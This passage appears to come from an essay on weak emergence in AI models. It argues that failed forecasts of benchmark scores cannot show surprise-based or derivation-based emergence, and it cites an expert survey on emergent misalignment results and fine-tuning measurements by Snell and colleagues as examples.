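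A failed forecast of next year's best score doesn't establish surprise-based weak emergence, because the forecasters may have misjudged what companies would do and when, rather than what a given training procedure would produce. To test for such emergence, researchers would have to describe the training procedure and data to competent forecasters, ask whether the model will have a particular ability, and then train it as described. The survey of experts before the emergent misalignment results were published came closer to this than any benchmark forecasting contest, because the experts were predicting the outcome of a particular experiment.

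A failed forecast also does not establish derivation-based weak emergence, because the forecasters may have used the wrong curve or lacked a measurement such as those Snell and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning.
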